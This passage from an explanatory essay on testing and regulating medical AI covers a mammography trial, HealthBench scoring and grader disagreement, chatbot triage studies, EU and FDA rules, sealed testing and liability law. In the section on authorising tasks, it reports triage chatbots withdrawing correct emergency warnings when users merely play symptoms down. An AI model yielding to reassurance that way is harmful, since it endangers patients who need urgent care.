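| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and the data are still consistent with a rate up to 18% higher, which would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. Earlier results from the same trial had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

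The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have appeared years later, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused any trouble. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, which would have risen to 78% even if the number of interval cancers hadn't changed.

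Testing the software on stored mammograms could have shown that it finds cancers, but not what happens when radiologists know the software has rated a woman low-risk and only one of them reads her mammograms. They might read less carefully, or more carefully because they have more time. Random assignment also makes the two groups similar apart from the screening method, so differences in their results are due to the method or to chance.

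Even this trial measured interval cancers as a stand-in for deaths, the outcome that matters most, and it covered only one screening programme. Publication came more than three years after the last woman enrolled, mostly because interval cancers take two years to appear.

### Raising the score without helping patients

Medicine has no well-documented equivalent of Volkswagen's emissions software, but training can accidentally produce a model that performs better in tests than in use. For example, surgeons' ink marks can sway a skin cancer model, and D'Amour and colleagues explain why training encourages this. Using the ink improves the model's score on test photographs with the same marks, because it lets the model copy the surgeon's judgement. The model can't do this for patients who haven't yet seen a surgeon, because they have no ink marks.

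The quality filter in the Thai clinics involves a milder version of the same conflict. A stricter filter should improve measured accuracy, because the model grades only the easiest pictures, but it also sends more people to another clinic. A requirement that sets a minimum sensitivity should therefore also limit how many pictures the filter rejects when ordinary staff take them in ordinary rooms.

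### Should outcomes alone decide what is "safe"?

These cases give a reason to define "safe" by patient outcomes alone, without technical tests. MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that the rules for a CE mark or FDA clearance focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes. Patients don't care about a model's AUC, and the sepsis and care management algorithms each did well on a measure that turned out to be the wrong one. An outcome trial also tests the model together with the conditions it is used in, including the lighting, the internet connection and the radiologist's attention.

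The main objection is that trials need enormous numbers of people to detect rare harms. The limit given earlier was 1 person in 1,250 losing sight because screening failed to refer them. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from one half as high, a trial would need about 59,000 people in each group (slightly more than the Swedish trial had) and years of follow-up.

Trials can also miss a complete failure in a small group. Suppose the mammography software missed every cancer in women with a certain implant, and one woman in 1,000 had it. The AI group would have included about 53 of these women, and probably none of them had cancer, since fewer than 1% of participants did. A tester with 100 mammograms showing cancer in women with that implant could find the fault within hours.

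A trial tests one version of a system, and by the time the results appear the manufacturer may be selling an updated one. The ten retinal models suggest that a retrained version can behave differently from its predecessor even if it gets the same test score. Repeating a five-year trial for each update is impossible. The practical alternative is technical validation, which means comparing the versions on the same patients, looking at everyone whose result changed, and repeating the stress tests.

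Outcome trials also require someone to choose a pass mark. The Swedish trial's margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, and the same data would have failed with a margin of 15%.

Defining safety by outcomes alone would therefore leave regulators unable to judge most updates and most rare faults. The case for requiring outcome evidence is strongest for a new kind of use, such as letting one radiologist replace two, because tests on stored images cannot predict how people will respond. Once a trial has shown that such a use works, technical tests can provide much of the evidence for later versions, as long as someone keeps monitoring results in the clinic.

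| Part of safety | Tests on stored or altered data | Silent testing at the hospital | Observing staff and patients | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the disease | Yes, for the kinds of patients and equipment tested | Yes, at that hospital | No | Yes, together with the staff |
| Rare technical faults | Yes, if the tester thinks of them | Only by luck | Only by luck | Rarely |
| Effects of an update | Yes, if repeated for each version | Yes, if large | Some | Only with a new trial |
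| Problems in the workflow | No | A few, such as missing data | Yes | Only through their effect on results |
| Benefit to patients | No | No | No | Yes, for the outcomes measured |

Some harms are too rare for any of these methods to find reliably before sale. If an unforeseen fault blinds one patient in 100,000, a study would need about 300,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Only monitoring after sale covers that many people, and it works only if someone connects the blindness with the software.

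## Can a general-purpose chatbot be tested for safety in health?

A retinal program does one job, so a tester knows what to put in and what should come out. But people also take health questions to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models and will discuss almost anything. By early 2026, ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

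### What goes missing without an intended purpose

The requirement for the retinal model specified a disease, a group of patients, a camera and a cut-off, but a chatbot's maker may specify none of these. One user might ask about a rash and the next about a child's dose of paracetamol, and users often leave out the most important fact. The chatbot answers in free text, which is hard to grade. If it recommends rest, mentions a warning sign and suggests seeing a doctor "if it gets worse", two physicians may disagree about whether that was good advice. Chatbots also generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

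A tester could deal with open-ended questions by drawing a random sample of real conversations, but rare failures are harder to test for. If a chatbot answering 40 million questions a day gave dangerous advice once in every 100,000, it would give 400 dangerous answers daily, yet a random sample of 5,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of containing none. Testers therefore write the dangerous cases themselves, and the result depends on which ones they think of.

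### How HealthBench works

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the chatbot's next reply, each with positive or negative points. The score for a conversation is

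score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available.

In an invented example, a chatbot replies to someone who reports crushing chest pain. The reply earns 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 4 for mentioning other warning signs, 3 for explaining possible causes, and 3 for using plain language. A reply that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 10 of 20, or 50%, the same as a reply that meets the other three criteria but never mentions an ambulance.

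The choice of questions and criteria matters a great deal too. A chart from OpenAI gives these scores for two older models:

| | All of HealthBench | "Hard" questions only | Criteria validated by at least two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |

Different numbers here could support calling GPT-4o either safe or unsafe. Average scores also hide how much replies to the same question vary. In the original tests, taking the worst of several replies to each question instead of the average lowered scores by about a third.

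Newer models are usually compared on HealthBench Professional, a later version for professional use, using scores adjusted for reply length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% at its launch in September 2026, according to the software company Vellum. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, but its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 56.6%, so an update can make a model worse at this test. These scores can't be compared with the older ones in the table because the questions are different.

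### Who grades the grader?

Physicians can't read every reply from every new model, so another language model, GPT-4.1, grades whether each reply meets each criterion. OpenAI checked this grader against 60,896 judgements by physicians. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the grader matched or beat the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven themes, and was never in the bottom third.

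That is a good result against a fairly low standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases they graded, and on 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals, where safety matters most. Some of this disagreement might be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer test cases would help only a little, though, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

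When two physicians graded the same reply in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, their scores differed by 23.5 percentage points on average. Random differences like these mostly cancel out over thousands of cases, but a systematic difference between graders does not. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. Even so, one model scored 6.4 points lower on the physician-validated criteria than OpenAI had reported, although other test settings may have contributed. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a wellness benchmark where a new grader moved the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 points.

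GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 2.5 points. A regulator that required "at least 60% on HealthBench" would have to keep both the questions and the grader's version the same, or an unchanged product could pass one time and fail another.

### Do the benchmarks measure what they name?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to assess the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most papers (78%) defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

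The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own, so it doesn't assess HealthBench, but its recommendations still apply. One is to check whether the required answer format affects the score. Another is to keep some questions secret, because models may have seen public ones in training. HealthBench's questions are public, but it does better on definitions, since anyone can read its criteria and object to them.

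None of these improvements would show what a person does after reading the reply.

### When the public uses the chatbot

Andrew Bean, the review's first author, also led a randomised trial of that question at the University of Oxford. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do, using either one of three chatbots or their usual method, such as a search engine.

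| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group. They identified the condition less often than people who used a search engine, who identified it correctly more than 40% of the time, according to Science News. Many gave the chatbot incomplete information, and some ignored a correct answer. Two people described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. It told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to get immediate care and the one who wrote of a "terrible headache" to rest in a dark room.

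The second row matters more for safety than the drop from 94.9% to 34.5%, which gets the most attention, because a person who calls an ambulance without knowing what is wrong still gets help. The models did poorly on that measure even without a human user, so better conversation could have helped only to a limited extent.

The volunteers weren't ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) dated from 2024. A later trial suggests that design can fix part of the problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information first, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. A chatbot's answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the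 one the user later reported getting from a clinician.

In 517 of these cases, the chatbot's list was also more accurate than lists from clinicians who read the same conversation. But the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. The accuracy figures cover only people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, and they don't show whether anyone sought care sooner.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

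OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported that the chatbot undertriaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, such as by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

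The 52% comes from 33 errors in 64 answers. Those answers were based on only four descriptions of two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the chatbot's 128 answers undertriaged the patient. The 52% is therefore a serious finding about two conditions but a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

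According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, which is designed for follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters, using other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a lettered answer and in all 25 when it could write freely, which seems to support OpenAI's objection.

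But the effect reversed on the four original emergency descriptions. Six models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original letter format and 50% of the time in free text. All of the free-text "errors" told the patient to be seen the same day, which falls between C (within 24–48 hours) and D. The AI judges had to choose one, and chose C. Whether the same day is soon enough for someone struggling to breathe is a medical question that the scale didn't address. Many free-text answers also depended on something the patient was asked to check, which a single-message test can't follow up.

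Another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' results is harder to blame on the format. In one case, a 27-year-old describes thoughts of taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline message in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results, even though those results have no bearing on the danger.

A chatbot can also avoid missing emergencies by sending too many people to hospital. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies but assigned the right level of urgency in only 43% of all 112 cases, and its errors tended towards more urgent care. The retinal model's cut-off involves the same trade-off, but nobody outside the company can see where the chatbot's cut-off is set.

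### Microsoft's simulated patients

AI has outperformed physicians by a wide margin in some tests. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

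This is consistent with the Oxford trial, because the two studies test different things. MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask, which is a real advance on exam questions. But its cases were simulated, and a patient may forget when the pain started or describe the worst headache of their life only as "terrible".

| Test | Who supplies the facts | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
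| HealthBench | A prepared conversation | Meeting physicians' criteria | What the person does next |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | A description by clinicians | The right level of urgency | Follow-up questions |
| Microsoft's study | A simulated case | The right diagnosis | Confused or forgetful patients |
| The Oxford trial | Volunteers acting out a scenario | The right condition and action | People who are really ill |
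| Breda and colleagues | People with symptoms | The diagnosis in a list of five | Whether they got the right care |

A company could truthfully advertise the Microsoft result for a product even if the public would do no better with it than with a search engine. The studies used different models, so nobody knows how large the gap between test results and public use would be for MAI-DxO.

### How the law treats chatbots in 2026

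The FDA's exemption for decision-support software covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients can't rely on it. Under its "general wellness" policy, revised in January 2026, the agency generally doesn't regulate low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claims about treating or diagnosing disease. Advice on sleeping better fits this description, but telling someone with asthma whether to go to hospital doesn't.

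Yet a product's status depends on its intended use, which the FDA judges largely from the maker's claims. Makers of consumer chatbots often say their products aren't for diagnosis or treatment. But Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI describing ChatGPT Health as helping to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which sounds a lot like triage.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed devices with generative AI in November 2024 and their use in mental health a year later. At the second meeting, the FDA asked about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would treat adults with depression. That product has a named condition and a defined group of patients, so the discussion didn't settle what to do about a chatbot that people use as a therapist without a prescription.

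European law has a similar gap. A recital of the MDR excludes general-purpose software from the definition of a device, even when people use it in health care. The intended purpose depends on the manufacturer's claims, so a firm that advertised its chatbot for triage would need a notified body to assess it, while a firm that sold an equally capable chatbot for general use might not. Consumer law can still punish false claims, as in a Texas settlement over an advertised error rate, but it doesn't require testing before release.

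### Authorising a task, a trial or a licence

One solution is to authorise a language model only for defined tasks. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, show that this can work when the task is narrow. The cancer registry in British Columbia uses language models to decide which pathology reports describe a tumour it must record. The auditors compared the models with experts who didn't know the earlier classification, and fixed the largest acceptable difference, δ, in advance. With expected expert accuracy p, the number of reports is

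N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / δ)² × p × (1 − p).

With p = 98%, δ = 2 percentage points, and z₁ = z₂ = 1.96 (for 95% confidence and 97.5% power), N is 1,506. The sample included only reports that older software had flagged, so the audit couldn't find tumours that software had missed. Still, a language model can fail this requirement. Chatbots are hard to test more because they lack a defined task than because of the technology.

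Some conversational behaviour can be specified just as precisely. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test triage chatbots, and found that the chatbots often withdrew a correct emergency warning when the user played the symptoms down without adding new facts. A system for Kenya kept the warning in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After changes, versions built on two different models kept it in all nine. Nine scenarios are too few to support a safety claim, and a final test should use new ones. But the test revealed a fault that user ratings probably never would have, because people like being reassured.

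Authorising a chatbot task by task leaves a gap, because users can ask the unauthorised general version the same questions. Closing that gap would require applying the law to uses that a company knows are common, regardless of its disclaimer.

Others want supervised trials. John Mafi, a UCLA Health physician quoted by Advisory Board, said such products need a controlled trial before release to make sure the benefits outweigh the harms. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes an early study in which physicians watched every chat. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 chats is consistent with a true stop rate of about 3%, and the study had no comparison group. Trials are also slow. The Oxford results appeared more than a year after the tested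 models were state of the art.

A third idea is to license chatbots somewhat like clinicians, with an examination, supervised practice, a defined scope and a body that can withdraw the licence. The examination is the weakest part, because the models in the Oxford trial could already identify nearly every condition by themselves. Medical licensing also depends on a doctor who passes this year being much the same next year, and on one doctor's mistakes affecting only that doctor's patients. A chatbot update, however, changes every copy at once. Supervised practice and the power to suspend a licence are more useful, particularly if each major update has to repeat a fixed set of task tests before release to the public.

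## Who checks the tests, and what makes a requirement enforceable?

An authority's power to suspend a chatbot's licence or take a retinal program off the market is useful only if the authority can tell when to use it. Suppose it suspects that a retinal program misses disease in too many patients. To act, it needs a claim about the program that evidence could disprove, someone with enough access to test that claim, and a consequence if the claim is false.

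Failing to meet the requirement for "sufficient accuracy" already has legal consequences. Under the MDR, a notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, and national authorities can order a product off the market. The AI Act adds fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the phrase sets no threshold that a test result could be compared with. If an inspector measures a sensitivity of 82%, the manufacturer can reply that 82% is sufficient for the intended purpose, and nothing in Annex I proves otherwise. That reply would fail only in an extreme case, such as a program that does no better than guessing, and even then someone would first have to measure its accuracy.

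A requirement to show a sensitivity above 85% on 500 diseased patients rules out this reply. If a program detects only 430 of them, it has failed by a rule its manufacturer accepted before the test. Technical validation supplies the claim and a method for checking it, but a law or contract has to provide access and consequences. Without consequences, a failed test may change little. For example, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after its poor results at Michigan.

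### What notified bodies look at

In Europe, notified bodies do most of the checking before sale. There were 51 under the MDR in October 2025, and almost all could assess medical software, according to BVMed's *Simplification* (2025). They mostly review the manufacturer's files, and a questionnaire they published shows what they look for.

Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a questionnaire from the European and German associations of notified bodies. IG-NB, the German association, wrote the earlier versions alone. The questionnaire asks whether the manufacturer derives measurable quality criteria from the intended use, whether it can reproduce its test results, and how it ensures that test data played no part in training. It also asks whether users blindly trust the product, and what measured level of performance after sale would lead the manufacturer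 to reconsider the product's risks and benefits. A similar checklist, Johner and Molnar's *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (2019), was also meant to make up for missing standards.

These are good questions, but Team-NB and IG-NB state that they place requirements on processes rather than products, and the questionnaire sets no minimum score. A reviewer objecting to a weak model could best rely on the question about whether the criteria match the state of the art, including available benchmarks. The questionnaire is stricter about products that keep learning in use, which notified bodies currently don't consider certifiable unless the manufacturer keeps their operation within the limits it has validated.

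Reviewers also have to decide how much evidence a product needs. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2023) tried to make those decisions more consistent in *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI*, part of CORE-MD, a European research project on the evidence for medical devices. They found many principles but little practical guidance, and proposed scoring each product on the three components of clinical evidence in European guidance (a valid link to the medical condition, technical performance and clinical performance). A table then shows which evaluations the product needs before and after release. This could reduce disagreements about which studies to ask for, but reviewers would still have to judge whether the results were good enough.

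### From reading files to running tests

Under the AI Act, notified bodies can examine the training, validation and test data if necessary, according to Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If the documents don't clearly show compliance, the notified bodies can run tests themselves or commission them. A system that fails the requirements on training data must be retrained before its manufacturer can apply again.

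The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have removed these checks for medical devices and other products that already fall under laws such as the MDR. BSI (2026), which runs a notified body, objected that biased or incomplete data could then go unnoticed. The European Union kept the checks in the final text, but they would matter less if the MDR reform takes devices out of the AI Act's direct scope.

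A legal right to test is of little use without patient data to test on. A notified body that reuses the manufacturer's photographs can find an arithmetic error or a mislabelled image, but it can't tell how the program performs on patients the manufacturer didn't include. Team-NB therefore wants independent, well-documented datasets. The European Health Data Space, the EU's planned system for sharing health records, might eventually provide them, but Team-NB doesn't expect it to be fully working when the AI Act's duties begin. Even examining the manufacturer's own data requires security measures and privacy agreements that Team-NB thinks may be too demanding for both sides.

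Staff may also be in short supply. BSI points out that authorities checked MDR notified bodies for their competence in medical devices, not in AI. Existing bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices start. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported that Team-NB had already told the Commission that too few bodies might be available. After the 2026 deal, Team-NB complained that legislators had left almost two years largely unused and then extended the deadline by only one year.

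### After the sale

The FDA also relies mainly on studies that manufacturers run, but it can shape them in advance, as it did with IDx-DR and does through special controls.

Once a product is on sale, national authorities in Europe can demand documents and samples and carry out their own checks, but not every country is equipped to do this for AI. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the World Health Organization's European region, which extends well beyond the EU. Only 54% of member states reported having an agency to assess and approve health AI, and fewer had one to monitor it afterwards.

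Notified bodies also monitor the products they certify. According to Team-NB's *Transparency* (2026), the proposed MDR reform would have them adjust this surveillance to the risk, using file assessments, reviews of safety reports and unannounced audits. RAPS reported that Team-NB's own plan would let a notified body reduce surveillance three years after the conformity assessment, and again after six years if no problems had emerged. A serious incident could immediately increase it again.

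That schedule makes sense for a device whose failures people notice. But missed retinal disease can go unreported for years, so surveillance of a failing program could drop just as cameras and patients were changing. Requiring a new measurement of sensitivity before each reduction in surveillance would solve much of this.

Hospitals are in the best position to notice such a change, but their staff may think checking is someone else's job. A radiologist interviewed by Goerss and colleagues had no time to check programs personally and assumed that someone responsible had checked every program that appeared on the desktop. The researchers conclude that users currently have to do the quality control themselves, and that many doctors don't know this, resulting in a "dangerous gap in responsibility".

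The study doesn't show how common this assumption is. Both published quotations about it come from the same radiologist, and the formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, which the other sites then compared with their own. Still, the assumption is reasonable for a busy doctor, since a CE mark is supposed to mean that someone has checked. The notified body has checked the manufacturer's evidence, but probably not whether the program works with the scanner at the doctor's hospital.

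A hospital can create its own enforceable requirement when it buys a program. The contract could require a sensitivity above 85% on the hospital's own patients, with a right to return the product if it fails. The hospital would then have a claim to test, the access needed to test it, and a consequence for failure, without waiting for a regulator. Few small clinics could gather data from enough patients to do this alone, but a regional health service could test once for all of them.

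### Independent testers

*Regulatory Frameworks for Development and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diagnostic Imaging Algorithms* (Larson, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) criticised the rules for imaging software, including Europe's. Larson and colleagues argued that the rules confuse the diagnostic task with the program that performs it, so each manufacturer in effect defines its own test, and regulators can't directly compare two programs for the same disease. They also argued that the rules describe safety and performance in too little depth, provide no resources for checking a program at each site, and leave conflicts of interest in place. They recommended defining the task separately from the program and encouraging third parties to evaluate the programs.

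Several organisations now offer something like this:

- The EU's testing facility for health AI and robotics, TEF-Health, started in 2023 with five years of funding. The Charité hospital in Berlin coordinates it, and developers can test products at partner hospitals and laboratories.
- In the United States, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, took up the idea.
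- Britain's medicines and devices regulator opened the AI Airlock in 2024. Selected companies work with the regulator there to find out what evidence their products need.

The Airlock mainly helps the regulator learn what to ask for, while the other two are closer to independent testing. But none of the three can make a manufacturer submit its product, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. An independent laboratory becomes part of enforcement only when a notified body, regulator or buyer requires its report.

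The laboratory also has to keep its test data secret. In a sealed test, the manufacturer hands over a locked version of its program, and the laboratory runs it on photographs the manufacturer has never seen and returns only the totals. Limiting the number of attempts is just as important. Suppose a program's true sensitivity is exactly 85%, so it shouldn't pass the test that requires detecting 441 of 500 diseased patients. It still has about a 2.4% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer could submit 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 38%. A laboratory can prevent this by counting attempts, publishing failures and regularly replacing its photographs.

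Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Manufacturers pay notified bodies and can choose between them, so a strict one may lose customers. A hospital laboratory may have helped develop a competing program or want the manufacturer's research money. A public fund would weaken both incentives if it collected a fee from every manufacturer and assigned the laboratories at random.

Rebocho and colleagues cite an estimate that certification under the AI Act costs 10% to 14% of development costs, or €200,000 to €280,000 for a program that cost €2 million to develop. They also found no formal rule on how often to repeat an audit. Most of the cost of a sealed retinal test would come from collecting and grading the photographs, so the cost per product would be much lower if ten manufacturers used the same set.

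### An advertised error rate in Texas

An authority can act on a precise claim even without a device law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals were using its products. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that an investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate".

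Texas relied on its ordinary law against deceptive trade practices. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* calls the case a reminder that states don't need new laws to regulate AI. Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that these terms last five years. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. According to HIPAA Journal, the company also said that there was no industry-wide way to classify the risk of hallucinations and that the agreement didn't mention the safety of its products.

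Pieces also advertised a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is equal to 1 in 100,000, so a reader needs to know how "critical" differs from "severe". The company had recently announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the claimed rate, fewer than about 54 of them would contain a severe error.

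To support such a claim with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Disproving it could be much quicker, because if the claim were true, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would contain two or more severe errors only about once in 20,000 tries. Paxton's office didn't publish its own error rate, so the case doesn't establish how often the software was wrong. But because Pieces gave a number, the state could ask for evidence, which it could hardly have done if Pieces had only called its summaries "high quality".

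In a later American case, the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement in April 2025 with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and said the tool had been built for academic writing. The order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. The product isn't medical, but a retinal program tested on one camera and sold for use with another would have the same fault.

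Both companies got into trouble over numbers they had chosen to publish, so a cautious competitor might decide to publish none. The AI Act removes that option for high-risk systems by requiring manufacturers to declare accuracy. A manufacturer could still declare a modest figure, but hospitals could then compare it with a competitor's.

### Inspecting the process

Process duties avoid much of this difficulty because an inspector can enforce them without running the model. The inspector can ask to see the risk file, the complaint log, the staff training records and the list of software versions. If a manufacturer released an update without the tests its own plan required, the inspector can prove it from the version history, whether or not the update harmed anyone. Inspections can also find problems that no accuracy test would show, such as unanswered complaints from clinics.

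As with other management-based regulation, a manufacturer can have its paperwork in order and still sell a bad product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid it when auditors came. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had checked the quality system and the design file. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that under the law then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act on signs of a problem. The MDR now requires unannounced audits that include tests of product samples.

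For machine-learning software, even an honest risk file depends on test results. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the known failure rates of its parts, but nobody can work out how often a retinal model misses disease by reading its code. If the file lists the risk as 10 missed patients per 1,000 screened, that number has to come from a test. Without a test, an inspector can confirm that the manufacturer entered a number, but not that the risk is acceptable.

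### Going to court

Liability law applies after a product has harmed someone. A patient who has lost their sight can sue, and a court decides whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Nobody has to define "safe" for all products in advance, and a large award could make other manufacturers more careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that approval through the FDA's strictest route blocks most such claims under state law. Nearly all AI devices are cleared through the 510(k) route instead, which generally doesn't give that protection.

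Some cases need no technical validation. If the software sends one patient's result to another, the clinic's records can prove it. A missed diagnosis is different, because even a good model misses some patients. Suppose a retinal program normally misses 10 of every 100 people with disease, but misses 20 on a cheaper camera. Ten of those 20 would presumably have been missed anyway. If m₀ is the normal miss rate and m₁ the higher one, the chance that the camera problem caused a particular patient's miss is

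(m₁ − m₀) / m₁.

Here that chance is 50%, just short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in American and English courts. If the program misses 25 of 100 on the cheaper camera, the chance is 60% and the patient could win. The patient's case therefore depends on two miss rates, which only a test can measure.

The new directive makes this easier for patients in Europe. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. A patient could prove such a breach much more easily with a measured shortfall than by arguing about the word "sufficient".

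| Fault in a retinal program | Can an inspector prove it from the files? | Can a patient prove it in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody handles complaints | Yes | Only if it led to harm |
| An update skipped its planned tests | Yes | Yes, but not that the update caused the harm |
| Results go to the wrong patients | Only if someone recorded it | Yes, from the clinic's records |
| It misses more disease on a new camera | Only with test results | Only with test results |
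| It works worse for one ethnic group | Only with test results | Only with test results |

Courts also hear only from patients who sue, and many patients never learn that a program missed their disease. But if a faulty update caused the miss and the clinic kept the photograph, an expert could run the photograph through the old and new versions of the program to check whether the old one would have caught the disease.
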